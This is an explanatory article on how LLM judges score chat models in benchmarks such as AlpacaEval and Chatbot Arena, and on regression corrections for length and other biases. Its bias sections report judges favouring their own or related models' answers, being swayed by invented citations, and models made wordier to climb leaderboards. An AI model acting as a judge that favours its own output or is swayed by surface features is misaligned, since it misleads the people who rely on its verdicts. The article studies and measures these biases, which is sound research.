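# LLM judges and regression corrections for length and other biases in benchmark scores

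## What is an LLM judge, and how do its verdicts become a benchmark score?

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that scores another model's answer or picks the better of two answers. Benchmark developers use LLM judges to rank chat models on tasks that have no answer key, such as drafting an email or explaining an idea. The verdicts depend on the quality of the answers, but also on their length, order and formatting. Researchers use regression, a standard statistical method, to estimate how much of a score comes from those three features and remove that part. The best-known example is AlpacaEval, a Stanford University benchmark whose default score has corrected for answer length since March 2024.

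### Why developers turned to LLM judges

Most older benchmarks ask questions with short, definite answers that a simple program can check. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, gave an example of what such checks miss. They asked two models a multiple-choice question about what happens when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds, and both answered that the money supply increases. They then asked for three examples of how this affects daily life. LLaMA-13B, which has no chat training, gave three variations on "increasing the money supply". Vicuna-13B, a version of LLaMA-13B further trained on conversations, explained the effects on interest rates, inflation and employment. The models differed only on the follow-up question, which an answer key doesn't cover.

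Fixed rules are bad at grading answers to open-ended questions because good answers vary so much. Metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE measure how much an answer's wording overlaps with a reference text, so they can underrate a good answer that is worded differently and overrate a poor one that shares many words with the reference.

People can grade such answers, but this is expensive. For *AlpacaFarm*, the project from which AlpacaEval grew, Dubois, Li and colleagues paid crowd workers a median of $21 an hour and spent $242 to evaluate one model on 805 instructions. A team testing dozens of versions of a model would spend that much on each one and wait days for each result. Simulating the judgments by prompting commercial language models cost the researchers about one forty-fifth as much.

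An LLM judge saves time and money, but it is only useful if its verdicts resemble human ones. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. According to AlpacaEval's documentation on PyPI, the judge in the first version of that benchmark matched the majority of crowd workers on 69.2% of comparisons, while a single crowd worker matched the majority of the others on 65.7%. The two comparisons with humans used different questions and annotators, so the gap between 80% and 69% probably means little. The AlpacaEval judge produced a thousand verdicts in 24 minutes for $13.60, while people took about ten hours and cost $300.

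However, a judge can agree with people as often as they agree with each other and still bias the benchmark score. One person's random errors tend to cancel out over hundreds of comparisons, but a judge with the same agreement rate may consistently favor one kind of answer.

### Scoring one answer or comparing two

In single-answer grading, an LLM judge gives one answer a score, say from 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two answers to the same question or declares a tie. With either method, the developer can also give the judge a reference solution, which helps most in mathematics.

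Marks take little computation, since each model needs only one pass through the questions. But Zheng and colleagues warn that a mark may miss a subtle difference between two answers, and that absolute marks are likely to shift more than relative verdicts when the developer replaces the judge. Comparisons are steadier, but the number of pairs grows quickly. Ten models make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. AlpacaEval avoids this growth by comparing every model with one fixed baseline model, so a hundred models need only a hundred sets of comparisons. However, every score is then relative to that baseline.

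### From verdicts to a win rate in AlpacaEval 2.0

AlpacaEval 2.0, released in January 2024, uses a fixed list of 805 instructions. Dubois and colleagues had assembled the list for AlpacaFarm from five public test sets, choosing the mixture so that it would resemble what people typed into a public demo of Stanford's Alpaca model. The baseline is GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from November 2023, and the judge is GPT-4 Turbo as well. An evaluation then runs as follows:

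1. The evaluated model answers all 805 instructions. The baseline's answers are already on file.
2. For each instruction, the software puts the two answers into a prompt in random order and asks the judge which is better.
3. The judge replies with a single token, the unit of text that a language model produces at each step. The software ignores which token came out and reads the probabilities that the judge gave to the possible replies. A near-certain verdict might come out as 0.97 for the evaluated model, and a close call as 0.55.
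4. The software averages these probabilities over all the instructions and multiplies by 100.

The result is the win rate: the average probability, in percent, that the judge prefers the evaluated model's answer to the baseline's. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, write it as

$$\text{winrate}(m,b) = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\left[f(z_m, z_b, x)\right]$$

where $m$ is the evaluated model, $b$ the baseline, $x$ an instruction, $z_m$ and $z_b$ the two answers, and $f$ the judge's probability for $z_m$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_x$ stands for the average over instructions.

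Three invented verdicts are enough to show the arithmetic:

| Instruction | Judge's probability for the evaluated model | Winner if each verdict counts as a whole vote |
|---|---|---|
| Write a birthday message | 0.95 | Evaluated model |
| Explain how tides work | 0.55 | Evaluated model |
| Plan a week of meals | 0.15 | Baseline |

The probabilities add up to 1.65, and dividing by three gives 0.55, a win rate of 55%. Counting whole votes would give two wins out of three, or 67%. The first version of AlpacaEval counted whole votes. The newer method keeps the information that the verdict on tides was nearly a toss-up. (Anyone who opens the raw files will find each verdict stored as a number between 1 and 2, so the software subtracts one before it averages.)

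A win rate lies between 0 and 100. A model compared with itself scores 50, and if model A scores 70 against model B, then B scores 30 against A. Any correction should preserve these properties so that the corrected number can still be interpreted as a win rate.

A full run of the benchmark costs less than $10 and takes under three minutes, according to PyPI. The documentation recommends it for quick checks during development but advises against using it for release decisions, partly because the instructions are simple and the judge may favor style over factual accuracy.

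Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?* dates the public leaderboard's last update to December 27, 2024, and a repository record at Ecosyste.ms shows the last change to the code on the same day, as of March 2025. The leaderboard contains no frontier model from 2025 or 2026, and the models in most published analyses of the benchmark, such as GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large, date from 2023 and early 2024. The maintainers have since updated the software, adding GPT-4.1 as an optional judge in August 2025, though Klu notes that scores from a different judge are not comparable with the published ones.

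Researchers also still report AlpacaEval scores when they test training methods on small models. Wizwand's *Chat on AlpacaEval Length Controlled (test)*, a page that collects published results, has entries from May 2026 for the training method G-Zero. G-Zero's best score on a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters is 27.86, compared with 24.12 for the starting model. Even a modest judge bias would matter for a difference of 3.74 points.

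### Chatbot Arena, the usual human yardstick

Researchers test an automatic ranking by comparing it with a human ranking, usually the one from Chatbot Arena. This public website opened in April 2023 and is now called Arena, according to the encyclopedia article *Arena (AI platform)*. A visitor types any prompt, and two anonymous models answer side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation if the choice is unclear, then votes for one model or chooses "tie" or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

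*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024. Arena put the total at more than 82 million in 2026. AlpacaEval's developers used Chatbot Arena as the target for their length correction, at a time when no other public source of human comparisons was as large. They called it a "silver standard" rather than a gold one because internet users may respond to surface features and overlook things that are harder to check, such as factual accuracy.

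Chiang and colleagues found direct evidence for that worry when they asked graduate students to re-judge random samples of past Arena battles. These experts didn't see the models' names and could use a search engine to check facts. The voters agreed with them on 72% to 83% of battles, while the experts agreed with each other on 79% to 90%. Most of the gap came from voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. In battles between GPT-4 Turbo and the much weaker Llama-2-13B, the experts preferred GPT-4 Turbo 89% and 87% of the time, and the voters 81%. GPT-4, acting as an LLM judge on the same battles, preferred it 79% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with each expert on about 80% of battles and with the voters on 76%, yet its overall win rate was closer to the voters' than to the experts'. Because benchmark scores are built from win rates, a judge's score can match the Arena's even when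 both differ from the view of people who checked the facts.

Chiang and colleagues expected the voters to be mostly hobbyists and researchers, typing into a chat window, so their prompts may not resemble those used in business or specialized fields.

Developers can also tune their models to appeal to the voters. In April 2025 the site's operators said that Meta had entered a version of its Llama 4 model customized "to optimize for human preference" without making this clear enough (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Willison also summarized a paper that accused the site of choosing a few companies' models for battles far more often than others, allowing private tests whose scale outsiders could not see, and silently retiring 205 of 243 public models. The ranking is also now part of a business, whose paid evaluation service has annualized revenue of $100 million according to Constantin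 (2026), *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar*. None of this makes the votes useless, but when AlpacaEval's results differ from the Arena's, the error is not necessarily AlpacaEval's.

### Logistic regression and the Bradley–Terry model

Arena votes come from thousands of different pairings, so a plain average of wins would overrate a model that faced weak opponents. The site needs a method that accounts for each opponent's strength, and AlpacaEval's length correction uses a closely related one.

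Logistic regression is a way of predicting the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. It adds up the relevant features, each multiplied by a weight, and converts the sum $s$ into a probability with the logistic function:

$$\text{logistic}(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

A sum of −1 becomes a probability of 27%, 0 becomes 50%, 1 becomes 73%, and 2 becomes 88%. The probability never reaches 100%, however large the sum. Fitting the regression means finding the weights that make the outcomes in the data most probable.

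The Bradley–Terry model (1952) is a logistic regression for contests. Each competitor has one number, its strength, and the sum $s$ is the difference between two competitors' strengths. Suppose model A beats model B in 73 of 100 battles. The best-fitting difference in strength is the natural logarithm of 73/27, or about 1. Only differences matter, so we can set B's strength to 0, which makes A's 1. Now suppose B also beats a third model, C, in 73 of 100 battles. C's strength is then −1, the difference between A and C is 2, and Bradley–Terry predicts that A would beat C 88% of the time, even if the two have never been compared. This assumes that one number per model is enough to predict every matchup. If C were unusually good at the kind of prompt where A is weak, the prediction would be wrong.

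Public rankings usually convert these strengths to the Elo scale used in chess, where a strength difference of 1 is about 174 points. The site's first post, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), computed Elo ratings directly, adjusting them after each battle. The operators later switched to fitting the Bradley–Terry model because it gives better statistical estimates. With either method, a gap in points corresponds to a win probability, and the gaps at the top are now tiny. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from a Chinese technology site, reported on September 7, 2026, that the first two models in the text ranking stood at 1507 ± 5 and 1505 ± 4. A two-point gap means a predicted win probability of 50.3%, and the margins of error overlap, so their order is close to arbitrary. The model in 22nd place, at 1480, would still win about 46% of its battles against the leader.

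### Covariates and rank correlation

Strength is sometimes not the only thing that decides a contest. In chess the player with the white pieces moves first and has a small advantage. A statistician can add this to the Bradley–Terry model as a covariate, a measured feature that enters the sum alongside the competitors' identities:

$$s = \text{strength}_A - \text{strength}_B + w \cdot \text{white}$$

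Here "white" is 1 if A has the white pieces and −1 if B has them, and the fit estimates the weight $w$ together with the strengths. If $w$ is 0.2, white has a 55% chance of beating an equal player. Without the covariate, the fit would overestimate the strength of a player who had white more often than others. Including it makes the strengths describe how the players would compare if neither had the advantage. For LLM judges, the covariate can be the difference in length between two answers, and setting that difference to zero is the central step in computing the length-controlled win rate.

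The last tool is a measure of how well two rankings agree. The Spearman correlation looks only at positions: it is 1 if two rankings put every model in the same order, −1 if one is the exact reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. With $n$ models, no ties, and $d$ for the difference between a model's two positions, the formula is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

If AlpacaEval ranks four models 1, 2, 3, 4 and the Arena ranks them 1, 3, 2, 4, the two middle models are each off by one position. The squared differences add up to 2, and the Spearman correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Dubois and colleagues chose this measure over the more common Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, because the relationship between win probabilities and Elo ratings is curved.

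Spearman correlation uses only the models' positions in each ranking, so swapping two neighbors that are practically tied lowers it exactly as much as swapping two neighbors with very different scores. Including a few very weak models, which any method would put at the bottom, raises the correlation without showing that the benchmark can separate the good ones. The correlation is also less reliable when the list is short. The first AlpacaEval judge reached a Spearman correlation of 0.97 with crowd workers' rankings, but that figure came from nine models, and the guidance on PyPI is not to use it as the main reason to choose a judge.

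## What besides quality moves an LLM judge's verdict?

Judge bias is a systematic gap between a judge's verdicts and a chosen standard, tied to a feature such as length or order. The choice of standard can greatly change the result. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) uses SummEval, a benchmark in which experts and crowd workers separately rated the same summaries. One LLM judge's scores correlated 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowd workers'. The gap remained with a judge 64 times larger, and a panel of three experts predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the judge did. The experts' ratings separated good summarizers from bad ones, while the crowd's ratings varied mainly with the article being summarized.

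Besides human ratings, researchers compare verdicts with known correct answers, with other judges' verdicts, or with the same judge's verdict on an edited answer. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, argue that anyone who wants a judge to match people should define bias relative to people. If people also like clear headings, removing a judge's whole preference for headings would move it further from them. Their statistical model, Bridge, expresses this as

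$$Z^{l} = \beta Z^{h} + \gamma^{\top} X$$

where $Z^h$ is people's underlying score for an answer, $Z^l$ is the judge's, $\beta$ is a scaling factor, $X$ is a list of features such as length, and $\gamma$ holds their weights. A judge whose weight for length is zero can still prefer long answers, but only to the extent that people do.

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses quality itself as the standard and distinguishes bias from error. A judge that accepts 7 as the square root of 36 because it misses the mistake has made an error, while one that prefers the same wrong answer because it is in bold type is biased. The two can overlap, since a judge that can't tell which answer is right may fall back on style.

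### The main kinds of bias

Most of the examples below are adapted from Zhou and colleagues, whose judge must choose between a correct answer ("0.9 is greater than 0.11") and a wrong one. The self-preference example comes from *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), a study of medical answers.

| Bias | What sways the judge | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Length | More words | The wrong answer wins after gaining a phrase about a detailed examination of the decimals |
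| Position | Place in the prompt | The judge picks whichever answer comes first |
| Formatting | Headings, bold type, lists | The wrong answer wins under a bold heading |
| Tone | Confidence, cheerfulness, flattery | The wrong answer wins by opening with "Undoubtedly" |
| Cited authority | References, real or not | The wrong answer wins by citing an invented textbook |
| Self-preference | The judge, or a related model, wrote the answer | GPT-5.6 Sol ranks its own answers almost three places higher than other judges rank them |

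Zhou and colleagues also test whether LLM judges respond to precise-looking numbers, a claim that most people prefer one answer, or a mention of the writer's gender or race. In another test, they put the words "wait, let me think about it" between the two answers, so that the second looks like a correction of the first.

### Editing one feature at a time

The most direct way to measure a bias is to change one feature of an answer, leave the content alone, and see whether the verdict changes. Zhou and colleagues did this for 12 biases in JudgeBiasBench. They started with pairs of answers in which human annotators had picked the better one. For biases of style, Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote the worse answer to add the feature and the better answer to weaken or remove it. For most of the other biases, the researchers added a sentence to the prompt or to one answer. To keep length from affecting the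 other tests, they dropped pairs in which the worse answer was more than twice as long as the better one.

Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged the rewritten pairs, and the researchers kept only those on which it still agreed with the human choice. This removes pairs whose meaning the rewrite had changed, but also pairs where the rewrite led Gemini 2.5 Pro to the wrong choice, so the benchmark may underestimate biases that strong judges share.

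The benchmark's measure of susceptibility is the bias sensitivity rate:

$$\text{BSR} = \frac{\text{verdicts that were right before the edit and wrong after it}}{\text{verdicts that were right before the edit}}$$

If a judge gets 80 of 100 pairs right and the edit turns 12 of those 80 verdicts wrong, the rate is 15%. Leaving out pairs that the judge got wrong from the start keeps most plain errors out of the measure. Here are the rates for five well-known models, in percent:

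| Judge | Length | Position | Formatting | Confident tone | Cited authority | All 12 biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2 | 9.6 | 22.1 | 5.9 | 3.1 | 10.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5 | 7.9 | 17.6 | 11.6 | 10.6 | 11.8 |
| o4-mini | 30.5 | 9.1 | 13.7 | 10.3 | 5.6 | 12.3 |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0 | 25.4 | 12.2 | 9.0 | 5.8 | 12.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0 | 52.8 | 41.1 | 35.3 | 28.2 | 35.2 |

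The four stronger models have similar overall rates but different weaknesses. A length edit overturned almost a third of o4-mini's correct verdicts, while Kimi K2 was more sensitive to position. Fine-tuning a model as a judge didn't guarantee robustness. Prometheus, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way, had an overall rate of 42.4%, worse than GPT-3.5 Turbo's.

A judge's accuracy on unedited answers is a poor guide to how easily edits change its verdicts. Zhou and colleagues also tested reward models, which give each answer a numerical score. Two of them, both built on Llama 3.1 8B, each judged 83% of the original pairs correctly. The edits overturned 11.4% of one model's correct verdicts and 23.3% of the other's.

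The sensitivity rate counts only changes from right to wrong, and some of those would happen without any bias. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right. The edits favored the worse answer, so most of the 291 must reflect inconsistency or side effects of the rewriting. The net loss was 93 verdicts, or 2.5% of those originally right. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 1,087 from right to wrong and 118 from wrong to right, a net loss of 31%. By this measure the gap between the two judges is much wider than in the table, though Claude's bias is still too large to be explained by chance.

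These judges date from 2025 or earlier. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested three newer ones with ordinary prompts. In one test they added fabricated citations and scholarly jargon to false answers and left the true answers plain. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the true answer 78.8% of the time, gpt-oss-120b 71.2%, and Gemma 4 26B 51.0%, which is about chance. Confident phrasing did much less harm. When the false answers used assertive language and the true ones hedged, the three judges were right 99.0%, 92.4% and 92.8% of the time. When wrong mathematics answers had professional formatting, they were right 97.6%, 95.2% and 91.2% of the time.

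The study gives no accuracy for unedited answers, so the judges might have made some of the mistakes without the edits. But the citation and tone tests draw on the same set of questions, and Claude Opus 4.6 was almost perfect on tone, so ignorance of the facts probably explains little of its 21% error rate on citations. That rate is also surprisingly high compared with the 3.1% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet on JudgeBiasBench's authority test, but the two tests use different questions and measures, and Yin and colleagues used heavier edits. Because the strength of the edit affects the result, a single figure for a judge's "authority bias" is hard to interpret without a description of the test.

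Editing a text can show that a feature causes a change in the verdict, but only if the edit changes nothing else. Language models don't reliably make such isolated edits. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found in *RATE* that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos when asked to change only the sentiment of a text. Comparing the original with the rewrite then measures the combined effect of sentiment and spelling.

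The researchers correct for this by rewriting twice. The model turns a negative review positive, then turns the positive version negative again, and the researchers compare the two rewrites. Both have clean spelling, so the effect of spelling cancels out. This works if rewriting has the same side effects in both directions and they don't interact with the feature under study. Length is harder to study this way because it is difficult to add 200 words to an answer without adding content.

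Even an edit that changes only the feature being tested can't show how much the bias affects a leaderboard, because that also depends on how much the feature varies between real models' answers.

### Swapping the order of the answers

Position is the easiest bias to isolate because researchers can swap the order of two answers without changing their text. Yin and colleagues did this with 500 pairs from Chatbot Arena. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same verdict in both orders on 87.4% of the pairs, Gemma 4 26B on 83.7%, and gpt-oss-120b on 80.0%.

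Weaker judges can be much less stable. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) used models from four open-weight families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) both to answer 194 prompts and to judge the answers. Swapping the order of the answers changed the winner in 55.4% of cases overall and 78.8% for Gemma.

A changed verdict isn't always a sign of position bias, since a judge may simply be inconsistent. Awuni and colleagues show how far inconsistency can go. Suppose that a judge leans toward one answer and picks it with probability $p$ each time, whatever the order. The chance that two verdicts disagree is

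$$2p(1-p)$$

which is never more than 50%, the rate for a judge that flips a coin. Gemma's 78.8% is far above this limit, so order must be affecting its verdicts. If a judge instead ignores the content and picks the first answer with probability $q$, swapping changes the winner with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$. A value of $q = 0.88$ gives Gemma's rate. Llama (47.3%) and Qwen (42.1%) fall below 50%, so for them the rate alone can't separate a mild position bias from inconsistency.

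Swapping also removes position bias from the average. A judge that always picked the first answer would give each model one win per pair, which counts as a tie, but the tie also hides any real preference on that pair. AlpacaEval's random ordering has a similar effect over many instructions, because position bias then adds noise to the win rate without systematically helping one model. Length bias can't be averaged out this way because an answer has the same length in either position.

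### Fitting a regression to many verdicts

Regression can estimate the effects of several features at once from verdicts that already exist. Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *Polyrating*, add covariates to the Bradley–Terry model. In its simplest form, the rating of model $m$ in a particular comparison is

$$\text{rating}_m = R_m + \sum_j \alpha_j f_j$$

where $R_m$ is the model's underlying strength, $f_j$ is a measured feature of its answer, and $\alpha_j$ is the weight of that feature. All models share the feature weights, so the weights describe the judge. The fit also pulls them mildly toward zero to prevent extreme estimates.

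The researchers measured length as the base-10 logarithm of the answer's length, readability with the Flesch Reading Ease formula, and repetition as the share of words that repeat earlier ones. Separate language models classified formality and sentiment. To express each bias in rating points, they multiplied its weight by the average difference between the two answers:

| Feature | Human judges | LLM judges |
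|---|---|---|
| Length | +40.8 ± 2.3 | +48.5 ± 1.4 |
| Position | +2.7 ± 2.4 | +37.5 ± 1.1 |
| Readability | +10.8 ± 1.8 | −3.9 ± 1.0 |
| Repetition | −4.6 ± 1.8 | +9.1 ± 1.0 |
| Formality | −15.2 ± 1.4 | −4.3 ± 0.8 |
| Positive sentiment | +7.9 ± 1.5 | +0.4 ± 0.7 |

With both human and LLM judges, a typical difference in length shifted scores by almost as much as the 50 points that separated the first and tenth models on Chatbot Arena at the time. The position of an answer affected LLM judges far more than people. People favored readable answers and disliked repetition, while LLM judges did the reverse.

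Doubling the length of an answer was worth about 39 points with people and 76 with LLM judges (the underlying weights are 131 and 252). The two figures for length in the table are more similar because the LLM judges saw answers that were closer in length. The longer answer was typically about 1.6 times as long as the shorter one, compared with twice as long for the human votes.

However, the human verdicts came from a public subset of Chatbot Arena, while the LLM verdicts came from WildBench, a benchmark of challenging tasks from real users. If harder tasks need longer answers, LLM judges would appear to favor length more than people do even if their preferences were identical. The difference in position bias is the easiest to trust, since an answer's position has no natural connection with its quality. The sign changes for readability and repetition involve small effects and could easily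 depend on the prompts. A cleaner comparison would need human and LLM verdicts on the same answers, as in Bridge.

A more general limit of regression is that it only finds associations. It can separate length from a model's average strength, because each model has its own $R_m$. But a model's longer answers may also be its better ones, in which case the length weight includes some real quality. The results of Ansari and colleagues have the same ambiguity. With eight models from 2026 as judges, doubling the length of a medical answer was associated with a rise of 1.31 places in a ranking of eight, after accounting for the question, the judge, the model that wrote the answer, and the answer's position. Completeness was one of the five grading criteria, so at least part of that rise may be deserved.

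### Do judges favor their own answers?

Self-preference is harder to measure than the other biases, because a judge that ranks its own answer first may be right. In the study by Ansari and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of the competing ones. But it had the best average rank across all eight judges, and its answer came first in 69.3% of their combined rankings.

The researchers compared how different judges ranked the same answer. Eight models answered 620 questions that practicing US physicians had submitted to a medical search platform. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, seeing them in random order and without their authors' names. To measure bias, the researchers took the average rank that the seven other judges gave an answer and subtracted the rank that its own author gave it. If the other judges rank an answer fourth on average and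 its author ranks it second, the bias is +2.

All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The bias was +2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol, +2.22 for GPT-5.6 Terra and +0.97 for Claude Opus 5, and it fell to +0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B. Even the two Qwen models, whose answers were the weakest, showed this bias, which a simple count of how often a judge picked itself would have missed. The bias for Claude Opus 5 was close to the largest it could have been, because the other judges already ranked its answers about second, only about one place from the top.

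The kind of verdict also matters, because a judge that scores strictly in general can still favor its own answers when ranking. On a 0-to-5 scale, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, but it ranked them above 93.7% of the competition.

These results show that self-preference persists when every judge evaluates the same answer, and therefore the same quality. Because the physicians' review of the answers was incomplete, the results compare judges only with other language models and can't establish which judges are right. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) has a similar limit, since it measures self-preference against a panel of three outside models. It reports that an answer's style and the data used in a judge's later training both affect the bias.

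A judge may also prefer its own wrong answer because it can't recognize the right one, in which case it would vote for a wrong answer whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* on 37,448 pairs in which the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior. They measured the probability the judge gave to its own answer, then replaced that answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question and measured again. Only the difference between the two probabilities counts as self-preference.

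The control removed an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. On mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers a 32.9% chance of being better than a correct one, but it gave other models' wrong answers a slightly higher chance. A substantial effect remained for some judges, such as Qwen 2.5 72B, which gave its own wrong answers a 54.1% chance, 20 percentage points more than it gave comparable wrong answers from others. About half of the tests still found a statistically significant preference. The judges were mostly models from 2023 to 2025, and nobody has applied the same control to the newer ones in the medical study, so some of the 1.22 places may also come from shared mistakes.

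Style may also affect a judge's verdict. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed differences in style by having ten models choose sets of 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200, all worded the same way. The models then rated their own and one another's choices on a seven-point scale. Seven of the ten gave their own choices higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated its choices highly. After excluding two judges that gave almost everything the same score, a regression that accounted for the quality of the choices and the strictness of each judge estimated self-preference at 0.003 points. With all ten judges included, a simple regression found a preference of 0.18 points, but one that let the bias differ between judges found no significant effect.

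If self-preference disappears when the writing is removed, judges probably respond to familiar prose rather than to authorship itself. The medical study fits this reading, since most of the bias was present when the names were hidden, and revealing them reduced it by 0.09 places. Labels can still matter. When Chae and colleagues told judges that a set of ingredients was "your own selection", scores averaged about 0.4 points higher than when they attributed it to "another language model", whether or not the label was true. A model may respond to "your own" without connecting a product name to itself, which could explain why the two studies differ.

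Judges also favor models related to them. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, each judge saw only other models' answers, including some from its own family. When the researchers compared different judges' support for the same family, judges from all four families favored their own, by between 3.4 percentage points for Llama and 8.4 for Gemma, with Qwen and Yi both at 7.6. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others made Qwen look heavily biased, at 16 points, and Yi not biased at all. But that comparison mostly measured which family wrote the best answers, since its results had a 0.95 correlation with the families' strength.

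Accounting for human verdicts on a subset of the pairs left the family effect essentially unchanged. This is some independent evidence that quality doesn't explain the effect, although the human labels were noisy, with the two annotators agreeing on only 66.5% of pairs. Familiarity accounts for more of the effect. Judges assigned about twice as much probability per token to text from their own family, and including this measure in the regression shrank the family effect by 61%. That is an association, and a judge may find text predictable partly because it is good.

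The average family preference was 6.7 percentage points. Awuni and colleagues compare this with the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, where the median gap between adjacent models was 1.09 points after length correction. The scales differ, but a bias of that size could plausibly reorder a leaderboard. AlpacaEval 2.0 is particularly vulnerable to this bias because GPT-4 Turbo is both its judge and its baseline. If the judge favors its own prose, every model that writes differently is at a disadvantage, even when its answers are as long as the baseline's.

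## How does the length-controlled win rate work?

AlpacaEval's correction deals only with length. It estimates what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. The judge saw only the answers the models actually wrote, so Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts, with the difference in length as a covariate, and use it to predict the verdicts at a difference of zero. The average of these predictions is the length-controlled win rate.

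AlpacaEval's developers did not correct for length at first, because their human judges also tended to prefer longer answers. But once the benchmark had a public leaderboard, teams could move up the rankings by making their models wordier, and the developers doubted that this would have worked as well on human judges.

### Length as a mediator

The choice of model affects the length of an answer, which in turn affects the judge's verdict, so length is a mediator. The model's effect on the verdict through length is the indirect effect, and the rest of its effect is the direct effect. For AlpacaEval, the direct effect includes the content of the answers, but also their formatting, their tone and any resemblance to the judge's own prose, so a length-controlled win rate does not measure quality alone.

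One way to isolate a direct effect is to hold the mediator at a chosen value. Schuler, Coffman and colleagues (2024), in *Practical challenges in mediation analysis*, give the example of a campaign to prevent childhood burns. The campaign works partly by persuading parents to turn down their water heaters. A city is about to ban settings above 120°F, and officials want to know whether the campaign will still be worth running. They need to know its effect when every heater is at the same setting, which statisticians call a controlled direct effect:

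$$\text{CDE}(k) = \mathbb{E}[Y_{1k}] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{0k}]$$

Here $k$ is the heater setting, $Y_{1k}$ is the number of burns with the campaign, and $Y_{0k}$ is the number without it. AlpacaEval's documentation on PyPI describes the length-controlled win rate in the same terms. The difference in length replaces the heater setting and is set to zero. Each verdict already compares two models, so a length-controlled win rate of 50% means the direct effect is zero.

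A confounder, unlike a mediator, affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. Age, for example, raises the risk of both Alzheimer's disease and death, so a study that ignores age will misjudge how deadly the disease is. Adjusting for a confounder improves the answer to the original question, but holding a mediator fixed changes the question. The raw win rate correctly measures how often the judge preferred a model's answers, while the length-controlled win rate estimates how often it would have preferred them at equal length. Schuler and colleagues point out that analysts generally can't tell from the data whether a variable is a mediator or a confounder, so they have to decide beforehand. Length is easy to identify as a mediator because the model affects the length of its answers, not the reverse.

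### The regression

Dubois and colleagues model the probability that the judge prefers the evaluated model's answer as

$$q = \text{logistic}(\text{model term} + \text{length term} + \text{instruction term})$$

The three terms are

$$\text{model term} = \theta_m - \theta_b$$

$$\text{length term} = \phi_{m,b} \tanh\left(\frac{d}{\text{SD}(d)}\right)$$

$$\text{instruction term} = \gamma_x\,(\psi_m - \psi_b)$$

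Here $d$ is the length of the evaluated model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, SD stands for standard deviation, and $m$, $b$ and $x$ mean the same as in the raw win rate. The fit estimates the Greek letters:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\theta_m$, $\theta_b$ | Strength of the evaluated model and of the baseline |
| $\phi_{m,b}$ | Weight of length when the judge compares these two models |
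| $\gamma_x$ | How hard the instruction is for the baseline |
| $\psi_m$, $\psi_b$ | How strongly each model's results follow that difficulty |

**The model term** is the difference in strength from the Bradley–Terry model.

**The length term** starts with the difference between the two answers' lengths, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much these differences vary across the instructions. Dubois and colleagues don't subtract the average difference, as is usual when standardizing a variable, so zero still means equal length.

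The function tanh then flattens large differences. It is 0 at 0, rises almost in a straight line at first, and levels off at 1 (or at −1 for negative numbers). If the standard deviation is 600 characters, an answer 600 characters longer than the baseline's gets a value of 0.76. Another 600 characters add 0.20, and 600 more add only 0.03. The researchers chose this shape because they expected extra length to have strongly diminishing returns. Without tanh, a single enormous answer could also strongly influence the fit.

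Each model has its own length weight, unlike in Polyrating, where all models share the weights. The March 2024 leaderboard suggests why this matters. GPT-4 and Guanaco 7B, a small open model, both wrote answers averaging about 1,365 characters, compared with 2,049 for the baseline. Length control raised GPT-4's win rate from 23.6% to 38.1% but left Guanaco's at 2.9%. If it had shifted Guanaco's win rate as much as GPT-4's on the logistic scale, Guanaco's would have almost doubled, to 5.6%. The judge probably rejected nearly all of Guanaco's answers whatever their length, which would have left the model's length weight close to zero.

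**The instruction term** accounts for the baseline being better at some tasks than at others. If the baseline writes excellent code and mediocre poems, $\gamma_x$ is low for the coding instructions and high for the poems. The model doesn't cause this difficulty, so the difficulty isn't a mediator, and the length-controlled formula keeps the term. Including it explains some of the variation in the verdicts, which makes the other estimates more precise.

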